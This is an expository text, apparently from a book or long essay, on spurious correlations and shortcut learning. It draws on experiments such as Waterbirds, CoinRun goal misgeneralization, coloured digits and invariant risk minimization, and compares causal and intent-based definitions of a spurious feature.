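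How much a model gains from the exceptions also depends on where it starts. Joshi and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds both from scratch and from a version already trained on other images. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Already trained on other images | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 65.7 | 12.8 |
| **Just Train Twice** | 83.1 | 15.7 |
| **GroupDRO** | 85.7 | 50.7 |
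| **Deep feature reweighting** | 90.6 | 50.8 |

The exceptions were the same in both columns. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent accuracy on average, so even the methods that put the most weight on the rare pictures did no better than chance on their worst group when trained from scratch.

### Coins at the end of the level

The most direct experiments on how many counterexamples a learner needs come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward takes the place of the label. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at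 the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were perfectly correlated. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

The team then moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. The team also trained agents with increasing shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and reached the end, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Randomising just 2 per cent of the levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and reached the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The game's rewards contain no mistakes, so in principle one such level would have been enough to rule out "reach the end" as the goal.

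An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the visible coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it a little. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the experiment and found no such influence, since its original agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The two teams used different training algorithms, and only the second gave its network a memory, which may explain the different results.

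Shah and colleagues also varied the counterexamples by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last part of every level and widening that part from one agent to the next. They averaged results over 10 training runs per setting and 1,000 episodes per test. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later collected it wherever it was.

The training levels could not establish that the goal is the coin wherever it appears. The rule "run to the last fifth of the level, then take the coin" earns full reward on all of them but fails when the coin is near the start. The counterexamples ruled out "reach the end", and the learner's inductive bias, its preference among the rules that still fitted, determined which of those rules it learned.

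The same kind of bias had the opposite effect in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They seem to have learned something like "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese," which fits all those mazes.

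The necessary evidence can be present in training and still have little effect, as another of Shah and colleagues' games shows. The agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The intended behaviour is to collect shields only while monsters are present. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present. When these agents played for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters and got fewer apples, although shields had never earned them a point. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

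All these agents were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, so the 2 per cent figure cannot be assumed to hold for current models. A newer experiment of the same kind suggests that it does not hold for other training set-ups either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was normally in the top left corner, but in some conflict levels was elsewhere within a square around that corner. The team varied the side of the square from 1 (just the corner) to 13 (the whole maze) and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on a plain random mix of levels did badly at every size.

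The alternative was to let an adversary, a second part of the training system, choose the levels. It favours levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that heads for the corner does badly on conflict levels, so this raised their share, and in some cases the agents learned to go for the cheese. The method works much like Just Train Twice and has the same limit. With a square of side 1, every maze has its cheese in the corner, so there are no conflict levels to favour.

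## Why counterexamples also depend on causal assumptions

A smiling face marked SAD with the label "happy" counted as strong evidence for the face rule because we assumed that one of the two features determines the label and that labelling mistakes are equally common on every kind of picture. Both assumptions are about how the labels were produced. Without them, a training set full of counterexamples can be as ambiguous as one with none.

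*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with handwritten digits. Each picture shows a zero or a one, in red or green, and is labelled 0 or 1. The shape matches the label in 75 per cent of the pictures, and the colour matches it in 85 per cent. Two opposite accounts of how the pictures were labelled would produce these figures.

In the shape story, a coin toss determines the shape, and the label follows the shape with 25 per cent mistakes. Somebody then colours the digit based on the label, even when the label is wrong. The colour matches the label in 80 per cent of one half of the data and 90 per cent of the other, or 85 per cent overall. In the colour story, a coin toss determines the colour, and the label follows the colour with 15 per cent mistakes. The shape comes last and matches the label in 80 per cent of one half and 70 per cent of the other, or 75 per cent overall.

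| What matches the label | Shape story | Colour story | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape and colour** | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| **Shape only** | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| **Colour only** | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| **Neither** | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

In both stories, the two labels are equally common and the error rates are the same for each label, so the four shares determine the probability of every combination of shape, colour and label. Even with unlimited pictures, a learner could not tell which story produced them.

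This is not due to a lack of conflict inputs, which make up 32.5 per cent of the pictures. In a thousand pictures, about 212 labels on conflict inputs follow the colour and about 112 follow the shape. If a designer applies the earlier odds calculation with a noise rate of 25 per cent, each of these labels multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of the feature it follows. Opposing labels cancel, so the result is about $3^{100}$, or $5 \times 10^{47}$ to 1, in favour of colour, even though colour is the wrong answer in the shape story.

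The calculation fails there because the colour usually matches the label even when the label is wrong. When a one is mislabelled 0, it usually also gets the colour that goes with 0, which makes it a conflict input. Labels are wrong on 65 per cent of the conflict inputs and on only 6 per cent of the other pictures. Estimating the noise rate from the other pictures would therefore give 6 per cent, which is not the true rate in either story.

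One fact from outside the data could decide between the stories. If the designer knew that the labellers misjudge the intended feature 25 per cent of the time, only the shape story would fit, because the colour story requires an error rate of 15 per cent. If the designer knew that labels are never wrong, neither story would fit, and the label would have to depend on something else. Counterexamples are decisive when the designer knows that the intended feature determines the label, and also knows how often and on which inputs the labelling is wrong.

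In a third story, a coin toss decides the label first, and somebody then picks a shape that matches it 75 per cent of the time and a colour that matches it 85 per cent of the time. The products are the same again, but neither feature causes the label.

### A rival story for every distribution

Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They write $X_v$ for the direct causes of the label, which they take to be the features a model should use, and $X_s$ for the remaining features. The label depends on $X_v$ and on noise $\epsilon$, and the learner sees an input $X$ that combines all the features without losing information:

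$$Y = g(X_v, \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \perp X_v, \qquad X = q(X_v, X_s)$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of". The data come from several environments, with no record of which example came from which. Theorem 1 adds one condition, $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. It then guarantees that there are other features $X_v'$ and $X_s'$ for which

$$X_v' \neq X_v, \qquad X_v' \cap X_s \neq \emptyset, \qquad P(X', Y') = P(X, Y)$$

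Every such distribution of inputs and labels could also have come from a causal model in which at least one of the incidental features causes the label.

The proof exchanges the roles of the features. With a single intended feature, it uses the fact that a joint probability factors in any order:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The right-hand side gives a procedure for generating the data. It draws the incidental features first, then a label that depends on them, and then the intended feature, which depends on both. Each step can be written as a fixed function with a random number as its noise, as the set-up requires. For the digits, this procedure replaces an account in which the label depends on shape with one in which it depends on colour. With several intended features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

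Many of these rivals are hard to believe. People know from how ornithologists work that a lake in the background doesn't cause them to write "waterbird" under a photograph of a sparrow, but the photographs and labels contain no information about how ornithologists work.

### The same digits with opposite answers

Lin and colleagues tested learners on both stories. CMNIST, a common benchmark of coloured digits, follows the shape story, and they built a counterpart called MCOLOR that follows the colour story. In the test pictures the incidental feature matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, so a classifier that goes by it gets about 10 per cent right. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

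| Method | Uses environment labels | CMNIST (labels follow shape) | MCOLOR (labels follow colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| **Learning from Failure** | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| **EIIL** | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| **IRM** | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| **Training on the intended feature alone** | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Ordinary training relied on colour both times because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. Its training accuracy was 86.4 per cent on one set and 86.3 on the other, so accuracy could not be used to tell which set would lead to poor results. Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to pictures that a shallow network gets wrong, also relied mostly on colour.

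Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) tries to reconstruct the missing environments. It trains an ordinary model and uses that model's predictions to split the images into two groups in which the suspected feature has very different correlations with the label. It then searches for a rule that holds in both groups. The ordinary model relies on colour, so EIIL treats colour as spurious, which is correct for CMNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. Lin and colleagues point out that several methods, including Just Train Twice, also assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature.

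EIIL succeeded on CMNIST because it tends to learn the weaker predictor, which happened to be the intended feature in that benchmark. That result alone would have looked like evidence that EIIL can find spurious features without outside help. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the only method in the table that learned the intended feature both times without the experimenters selecting that feature for it, and it needed environment labels to do so.

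### What environment labels add

The two halves of the digit data are two environments. If a record shows which half each picture came from, the two stories no longer predict the same data:

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape story** | 75% in both halves | 80% in one half, 90% in the other |
| **Colour story** | 80% in one half, 70% in the other | 85% in both halves |

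It takes little data to detect a feature whose link with the label shifts between environments. With a thousand pictures from each half, the difference between 80 and 90 per cent is about six times its standard error.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure. A causal model generally keeps predicting well when somebody intervenes on the predictors or changes the whole environment, while a non-causal model can predict very badly. The procedure therefore collects all the models whose accuracy stays the same across settings. This collection includes the causal model with high probability, but it may include other models too.

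Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives the condition as a formula:

$$Y \perp E \mid \varphi(X)$$

Here $E$ is the environment and $\varphi(X)$ is whatever the model extracts from the input. Once $\varphi(X)$ is known, the environment should give no further information about the label. In the shape example, shape meets this condition and colour does not. Neither do shape and colour together, because on inputs where the two conflict, the label follows the colour 57 per cent of the time in one half and 75 per cent in the other.

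*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which Lopez-Paz co-wrote, looks for a $\varphi$ on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. For the usual measures of error this amounts to equal averages, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a proof:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \varphi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \varphi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

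This condition has to hold only for values $h$ that occur in both environments, which leaves a loophole. If X-rays carry a stamp that identifies the hospital, a rule can use the stamp to weight the chest drain differently at each hospital. No value of $\varphi$ then occurs at two hospitals, so the condition holds because there are no shared values to compare.

A larger assumption is that the link between the intended feature and the label stays the same. The lower row of the table also fits a case where the designer cares about shape but the labellers became careless. They misjudge the shape 20 per cent of the time in one half and 30 per cent in the other, while the colour matches their labels 85 per cent of the time in both. Every probability, within each half and overall, is the same as in the colour story, so the invariance test would select colour, the wrong feature. Wang, He and Cui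 (2026) make the general point in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that associations in finitely many environments do not determine how sensitive each feature is to the environment without structural assumptions or prior causal knowledge.

The assumption can fail even if nobody is careless. Suppose the label records how a person feels, and 90 per cent of happy people smile but only 10 per cent of unhappy people do. Where half the people are happy, a smile means happiness 90 per cent of the time. Where one person in ten is happy, it means happiness only 50 per cent of the time. Happy and unhappy people smile at the same rates in both places, yet the link between smile and label has shifted, and the test would reject the smile. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for tasks in which the label causes the input, and its experiments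 keep the classes balanced to avoid it.

Designers also cannot derive the environments from the labelled examples. Sorting the digits by whether the shape matches the label gives one group with a match rate of 100 per cent and another with 0, which makes shape look unstable. Sorting them by whether the colour matches makes colour look unstable in the same way. Lin and colleagues prove that grouping examples by input and label together can break the relationship that should stay fixed, and EIIL is an example of this.

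Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, groups the examples using side information, such as the time or place of a photograph. The side information must add nothing about the label once the intended features are known. For every incidental feature, it must also allow some split of the examples across which that feature's link to the label changes. Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary and together sufficient for the method to work, given some technical assumptions.

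In one test, models detected smiles in CelebA portraits whose labels were correlated with gender. With one annotation as side information, accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6 per cent, the same as for ordinary training. With seven annotations it was 67.3 per cent, and IRM with environments built from gender itself reached 75.0 per cent. In another test, which used satellite data, accuracy for Africa was 66.1 per cent with each site's location as side information, 62.5 per cent with climate records and 58.3 per cent with ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate records to the direct information those records contain about land cover.

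### Environments with the same correlation

Suppose that ten photographers contribute to HappyFaces, and every one of them prints HAPPY on smiling faces and SAD on the others. In each photographer's pictures the face $c(X)$ equals the word $s(X)$, so for every environment $e$

$$P(Y \mid c(X), E = e) = P(Y \mid s(X), E = e)$$

If the face passes the invariance test, so does the word. If some photographers make more labelling mistakes than others, both features fail it. Differences between photographers in lighting, the ages of their sitters or the share of smiles would not separate the two features.

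A partial correlation can defeat the test too, if it is equally strong everywhere. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a linear-Gaussian model, in which every relation is a weighted sum and all the noise follows a bell curve:

$$Y = \langle w^*, X_{\text{inv}} \rangle + \epsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

This is the shape example with continuous quantities. The intended features $X_{\text{inv}}$ have the same standard normal distribution in every environment and produce the label $Y$ through the weights $w^*$. The label then produces the incidental features $X_{\text{sp}}$ with strength $\mu^{(e)}$, which is the only thing that may vary between environments. The noise $\eta^{(e)}$ keeps the correlation from being perfect, so conflict inputs occur.

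If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, the shift $\gamma$ described earlier is zero and the intended part of the input is unidentifiable. This is the zero-diversity corollary. It holds because all the environments then have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the distribution of the label given any candidate set of features is also the same in every environment. Every candidate, including the incidental ones, therefore passes the invariance test, and dividing the data into environments provides no information beyond the pooled distribution.

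However, Zhou and colleagues show that, barring exceptional coincidences, the test does identify the intended part when the differences between environments cover every incidental direction. With $m$ independent incidental directions, this takes at least $m+1$ environments, though fewer may be enough if the incidental features have more structure.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, reach a similar result without assuming bell curves. Let $h(X_{\text{sp}})$ be anything that a model can compute from the incidental features. If it predicts the label equally well in every group, the best predictor that passes the test is

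$$f(X) = P(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}}, h(X_{\text{sp}}))$$

and this predictor fails when the link changes. Suppose that objects in a set of photographs have a typical colour and a typical background. If only the background's link with the label shifts between groups, invariant learning can remove the background and keep the colour.

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Zhou and colleagues ran tests on artificial data, typically with 4 intended features among 20. In one test, the learner picked the right features 20 per cent of the time when the environments were nearly uniform, about what random choice would achieve, and always picked them when the environments varied strongly. Their tests on coloured digits are harder to interpret. When the environments went from identical to very different, accuracy on the worst group rose from 61 to 84 per cent for IRM, but it also rose from 54 to 76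 per cent for ordinary training, which ignores environments. IRM's advantage barely changed, so most of the improvement cannot come from comparing environments.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on text. They inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" into book reviews so that the word agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Ordinary training classified 11.7 per cent of the test reviews correctly, and IRM classified 67.2 per cent correctly. IRM was more accurate on the test data in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but less accurate on data like the training data. Its advantage on the test data tended to grow with the difference between the environments. When the difference was zero, the environments were statistically identical and IRM reduced to ordinary training.

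These results come from environments that the experimenters built to differ in the incidental feature. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there was limited evidence that IRM outperforms ordinary training. One possible reason, according to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), is that the simplified penalty used in practice can allow a spurious feature when the environments are very similar.

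### Changing one feature and holding the other fixed

Environments contain changes that somebody else made, often for unknown reasons, whereas an *intervention* is a deliberate change to one quantity. Lopez-Paz cites the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which an intervention on a feature changes it so that any resulting change in the label comes only from that feature. Somebody who repaints a digit by coin toss, leaves its shape alone and then obtains a label meets this definition, because the toss is independent of the shape and of the labeller's mistakes.

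The three stories about the digits have the same observed data but differ under interventions:

| | Colour matches the label, as observed | Colour matches, colour set by coin toss | Shape matches the label, as observed | Shape matches, shape set by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape story** | 85% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| **Colour story** | 85% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| **Label first** | 85% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

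If the label depends only on the shape, a colour chosen by coin flip matches the label half the time. If the label depends on the colour, it matches the colour the coin chose, apart from the usual 15 per cent of mistakes. If the label is set before both features, changing either feature doesn't change the label.

Random colouring also corrects the odds calculation. In the shape story, the labels on naturally occurring conflict inputs follow the shape only 35 per cent of the time, because the colour tends to match the label even when the label is wrong. If a coin flip sets the colour instead, mistakes are as common on conflict inputs as on other pictures, and 75 per cent of the labels follow the shape. Each counterexample is then evidence for whichever feature its label matches.

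When features are perfectly correlated, an intervention supplies an input that the training source never produces. For example, replacing the word on a smiling face with SAD and asking the labeller to label the new image creates a counterexample that the labelled part of HappyFaces lacks.

Holding the other feature fixed can be hard in practice. If the new word covers part of the mouth, the expression changes too, so a change in the label can't be attributed to one feature. The changed picture also needs a new label, for the same reason that the labels of UNMASK's edited texts have to be checked.

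## What it means to call a feature spurious

Researchers use "spurious" in two main ways. On the *causal account*, a feature is spurious if it does not cause the label, regardless of what anyone wants. On the *intent account*, it is spurious if the designer did not mean it to count. Consider an emotion recogniser trained on faces with words printed on them, where the labellers look at the faces. If only the word on a smiling face is changed, the labeller still writes "happy", so the word does not cause the label. The designer did not mean the word to count either, so it is spurious on both accounts. In other cases, a feature is spurious on one account but not the other.

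### The causal account

The causal account comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because some third quantity affects both of the correlated ones. On this account, spuriousness is a fact about the world that helps explain why classifiers fail. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews in this set. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

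The example illustrates a general reason to distrust links that are not causal. A complex causal system usually consists of smaller independent parts, and moving to a new setting tends to change only a few of them. People's feelings about pizza can differ between websites, but the meaning of "amazing" rarely does.

Occasionally we know for certain what determines the label, because people designed the process that produces it. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on a given problem. Both programs search for the lowest value of a function and use only the order of the values they find. Stretching the scale without changing the order therefore cannot affect how either program runs, so calling the scale irrelevant does not depend on anyone's preferences. A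 model that could also see features of the scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in results on ordinary test problems but 23 per cent on stretched ones, although the right answers were the same. A model restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged explained 45 per cent on both.

The account has trouble with features that predict an outcome well without causing it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not affect the tide, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. The link is very stable, and there seems to be little reason for a person without an almanac not to rely on it.

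A cause can be an unreliable predictor of its effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. Predicting C from A works until something else interferes with B. A light switch controls the light in a room, but anyone who infers that the room is lit because the switch is on will be wrong during a power cut.

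The direction of causation can also be unclear. Eisenstein notes that a writer may have had the label in mind while composing the text, in which case the label caused the words. Likewise, a photographer might decide that a picture will be a "happy" one, ask the sitter to smile and then print the word on it. Read strictly, the causal account makes both the smile and the word spurious, since neither caused the label. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for image classifiers, avoids this by allowing causation in either direction in its definition. But under that definition neither feature is spurious, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them either.

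### The intent account

Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task "in the intended way". In their version of the Waterbirds example, the background is spurious because people want the model to classify the bird itself. If people wanted the birds sorted by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. The definition covers correlations that exist in nature, such as the one between waterbirds and water, and those created by careless data collection, such as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

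Intent also determines which policy counts as correct in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that take instructions in words. In training, each instruction always appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. The intended policy follows the instruction, and the shortcut policy follows the cue. To tell them apart, the researchers pair instructions with the wrong cues and count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. Someone who wanted a robot to obey visual signals and ignore verbal instructions could use the same training pairs.

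On the causal account, a feature that helps cause the label is not spurious, even if nobody wants a model to use it. Bell and Wang mention a tool Amazon built to screen job applicants, which marked down women's résumés because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. If recruiters at some company let an applicant's sex influence their decisions, then sex helped cause the labels and is not spurious on this account, though few employers would accept that as a reason to let a model use it.

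A designer's intentions can be incomplete. Before heart surgery existed, people who defined death by the heartbeat had no view about a patient whose heart a surgeon stops and restarts. Designers can also be mistaken. One who wants to detect collapsed lungs might choose the chest drain, a treatment for the condition, as a feature, and the classifier would then miss untreated patients. The drain is not spurious if intent means the designer's choice of features, but it is spurious, and the designer has made an error, if intent means the project's purpose of finding collapsed lungs. The second reading is more sensible, but it makes spuriousness depend on facts about the world as well as on intent, because wanting to detect a condition does not tell anyone which features indicate it.

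The accounts conflict most clearly on HappyFaces itself. Suppose the designer of the text extractor reuses the emotion project's pictures and labels, which people assigned by looking only at the faces. The printed word did not cause any of those labels, but it is what the new program should read.

| Feature and task | Causal account | Intent account |
|---|---|---|
| **Printed word**, to recognise emotions; labellers went by the face | Spurious | Spurious |
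| **Printed word**, to extract text; same pictures and labels | Spurious | Not spurious |
| **Brightness of the night**, to predict the tide | Spurious | Not spurious |
| **Applicant's sex**, where past recruiters went by it | Not spurious | Spurious |

### How researchers justify the word

Bell and Wang examined which meaning researchers have in mind. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF, which left 713. They screened a random 200 of these, found 49 relevant and added 16 that those papers often cited. Both of them read and coded these 65 papers independently, then compared notes and settled on a list of categories. They applied the list to the other 513 papers with the help of an assistant, looking out for rationales that did not fit, and ended with a sample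 of 287. Four ways of justifying the word, which they call pragmatic frames, covered what they found:

| Frame | Models should use correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalizability** | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| **Relevance** | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| **Harmfulness** | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| **Human-likeness** | a human would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |

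Only 12 papers, or 4 per cent, relied on a formal causal definition. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a paper can belong to several frames. The categories reflect the judgement of two readers. They describe how researchers justify their work in print, which may differ from how they think about it. Including "shortcut" in the search probably lowered the share of causal definitions, since statisticians never gave that word a causal definition. Even so, 4 per cent is low for what is supposed to be the standard meaning.

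One case can fall under all four frames. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Bell and Wang point out that a critic could object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that the classifier will fail at other hospitals, that no doctor would diagnose this way, or that patients may be harmed.

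Relevance, human-likeness and harmfulness mostly belong with the intent account, because they depend on what somebody wants. Relevance can also depend on which labels are available. One ImageNet photograph shows a person holding up a fish. The categories include "tench", the name of the fish, but neither "angler" nor "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer might have disagreed.

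If a feature is spurious only when its correlation fails to generalize, then moonlight is a good predictor of tides, even though it doesn't cause them. But generalizability is less a matter of fact than it seems, because someone has to choose which distributions the correlation must hold in, for instance whether the next photographs will come from another city or another continent. Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation had to hold in every possible distribution, every correlation would be spurious, since there is always some distribution where it fails.

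### Definitions that need exceptions

Several published definitions of a spurious feature refer to a pattern in the data instead of to causes or to what the designer wants the model to use. These definitions work on datasets like Waterbirds, but they depend on examples where the feature and the label disagree, and a perfect correlation leaves no such examples in the training data.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and that occurs with more than one label. In its example, an attribute $a$ appears with both $y$ and $y'$, so a model that uses $a$ to predict $y$ goes wrong on the examples labelled $y'$. The water backgrounds in Waterbirds fit this definition because they appear behind 184 landbirds. Removing the set's 240 exceptions, the only evidence against the background, would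 leave water only behind waterbirds, and the background would no longer count as spurious. By the same definition, the labelled part of HappyFaces contains no spurious correlation. Steinmann and colleagues object to an earlier version of the definition, arguing that a perfect correlation can also be spurious and that a correlation's strength should not decide the matter.

Definitions based on conditional independence also break down. Let $L$ be the label, $C$ the feature that ought to count and $S$ the spurious one. Tanaka and colleagues require that $S$ carry information about the label beyond what $C$ provides in training, but not once the model is in use:

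$$S \not\perp L \mid C \;\text{ in training}, \qquad S \perp L \mid C \;\text{ in use}$$

This describes their own data well, because the features of the scale did improve predictions on ordinary problems. In HappyFaces, the expression determines the word, so the word adds no information and the first condition fails. The condition also fails with the expression as $S$, so neither feature can be spurious.

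Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, use a simple causal graph in which $C$ accounts for the link between the spurious feature $S$ and the label $L$, so that $S \perp L \mid C$ in the data. On the labelled HappyFaces pictures, this condition holds with the word as $S$ and the expression as $C$, and it holds equally well with the two swapped. The pictures therefore cannot show which feature is spurious under this definition. Singla and Feizi call their formal definition incomplete because the graph may leave out other confounding factors.

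Correlation alone can also be too broad a test. Eisenstein examines a proposal by Matt Gardner and colleagues (2021) that in language tasks any correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, because context can always reverse what a word conveys. Both the smile and the word in HappyFaces would be spurious by that standard. Eisenstein also shows that a feature can matter without correlating with the label. If reviewers write "is great", "isn't great", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" equally often, then neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the verdict by itself, but changing either one reverses it.

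Looking for exceptions outside the training set avoids some of this. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, admit that "a proper definition of spurious features is difficult". Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain some feature. The feature is correlated with the class, but does not imply it, when

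$$C_k \cap S \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad S \setminus C_k \neq \emptyset$$

A feature that occurs with a class but is not part of it becomes spurious when a classifier treats it as a sign of that class. For example, hummingbird feeders appear in ImageNet's training photographs only in pictures labelled "hummingbird", and about 15 per cent of those pictures clearly show one. When researchers collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird".

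This works because we already know that a feeder is not a hummingbird. To apply the definition to HappyFaces, we have to know whether a glum face marked HAPPY belongs to the class "happy". If it does not, the word is the correlated feature; if it does, the expression is, because a smile marked SAD then falls outside the class. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) has the same gap. It calls a feature a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, as measured by performance on conflict inputs, and measuring that performance requires knowing the right answers for those inputs.

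### A dog without limbs

Singla and Feizi ran into the difficulty of wording when they asked people to pick out spurious features. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, they took the five internal features that contributed most to a trained network's decision. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant region highlighted, next to a definition of the category and some example pictures. They decided whether the region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and these came from 93 categories. For three categories (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

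In their first trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. They had applied the definition correctly, and by the same reasoning the tail or the ears would be spurious too, as long as the rest of the dog remained. The researchers changed the wording so that core attributes are part of the object's definition and spurious ones are not, which made limbs core attributes of a dog.

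The original wording is a rough causal test, and it fails because several features are each enough to identify the dog. Something similar could happen in HappyFaces if the labellers write "happy" whenever they see either a smile or the word. When a picture has both, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so each feature seems dispensable even though the label depends on having at least one of them. The new wording avoids this by relying on the meaning of "dog", which the workers already knew or could look up in the definition beside the pictures.

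### Hearts and kidneys

Two terms can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) uses *extension* for the class of all things that a general term is true of. His example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every animal that has one organ also has the other, both terms apply to the same list of animals. Somebody who learned a new word from that list alone could not tell whether it was about hearts or kidneys.

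Labels are a partial list of this kind. They give some of the things that "happy" applies to, and the designer's meaning makes a difference only for pictures not on the list. The two designers have the same labels but mean different things by "happy."

Quine was right to write "perhaps", because surgeons sometimes remove both of a patient's kidneys and dialysis keeps the patient alive, with a heart and no kidney. Before dialysis, the two terms would have looked inseparable to anyone who went by living people. Extensions can therefore agree over a narrower or wider range of cases. "Smiling" and "marked HAPPY" agree on the labelled pictures, but someone could separate them by printing a new one. "Has three equal sides" and "has three equal angles" agree on every possible triangle.

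### If the features never come apart

If two features agree on every input, and not only in training, a model's predictions are the same whichever one it uses, so calling one of them spurious makes no difference to prediction. The minimum error described earlier is zero in this case because there are no conflict inputs.

A training set cannot establish that two features will never separate, because that claim covers every input the model will ever receive. Using the model may itself cause them to separate. For example, if a photo service promotes pictures that its classifier labels "happy", and the classifier relies on the word HAPPY printed in the picture, people will probably start adding the word to pictures that aren't happy.

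The objection also assumes that a model detects both features perfectly. Suppose every smiling face in the world did have HAPPY printed on it. A classifier that relies on the face would still do worse in poor light, and one that relies on the word would do worse when the print is smudged. The two would make different mistakes even though the features were perfectly correlated.

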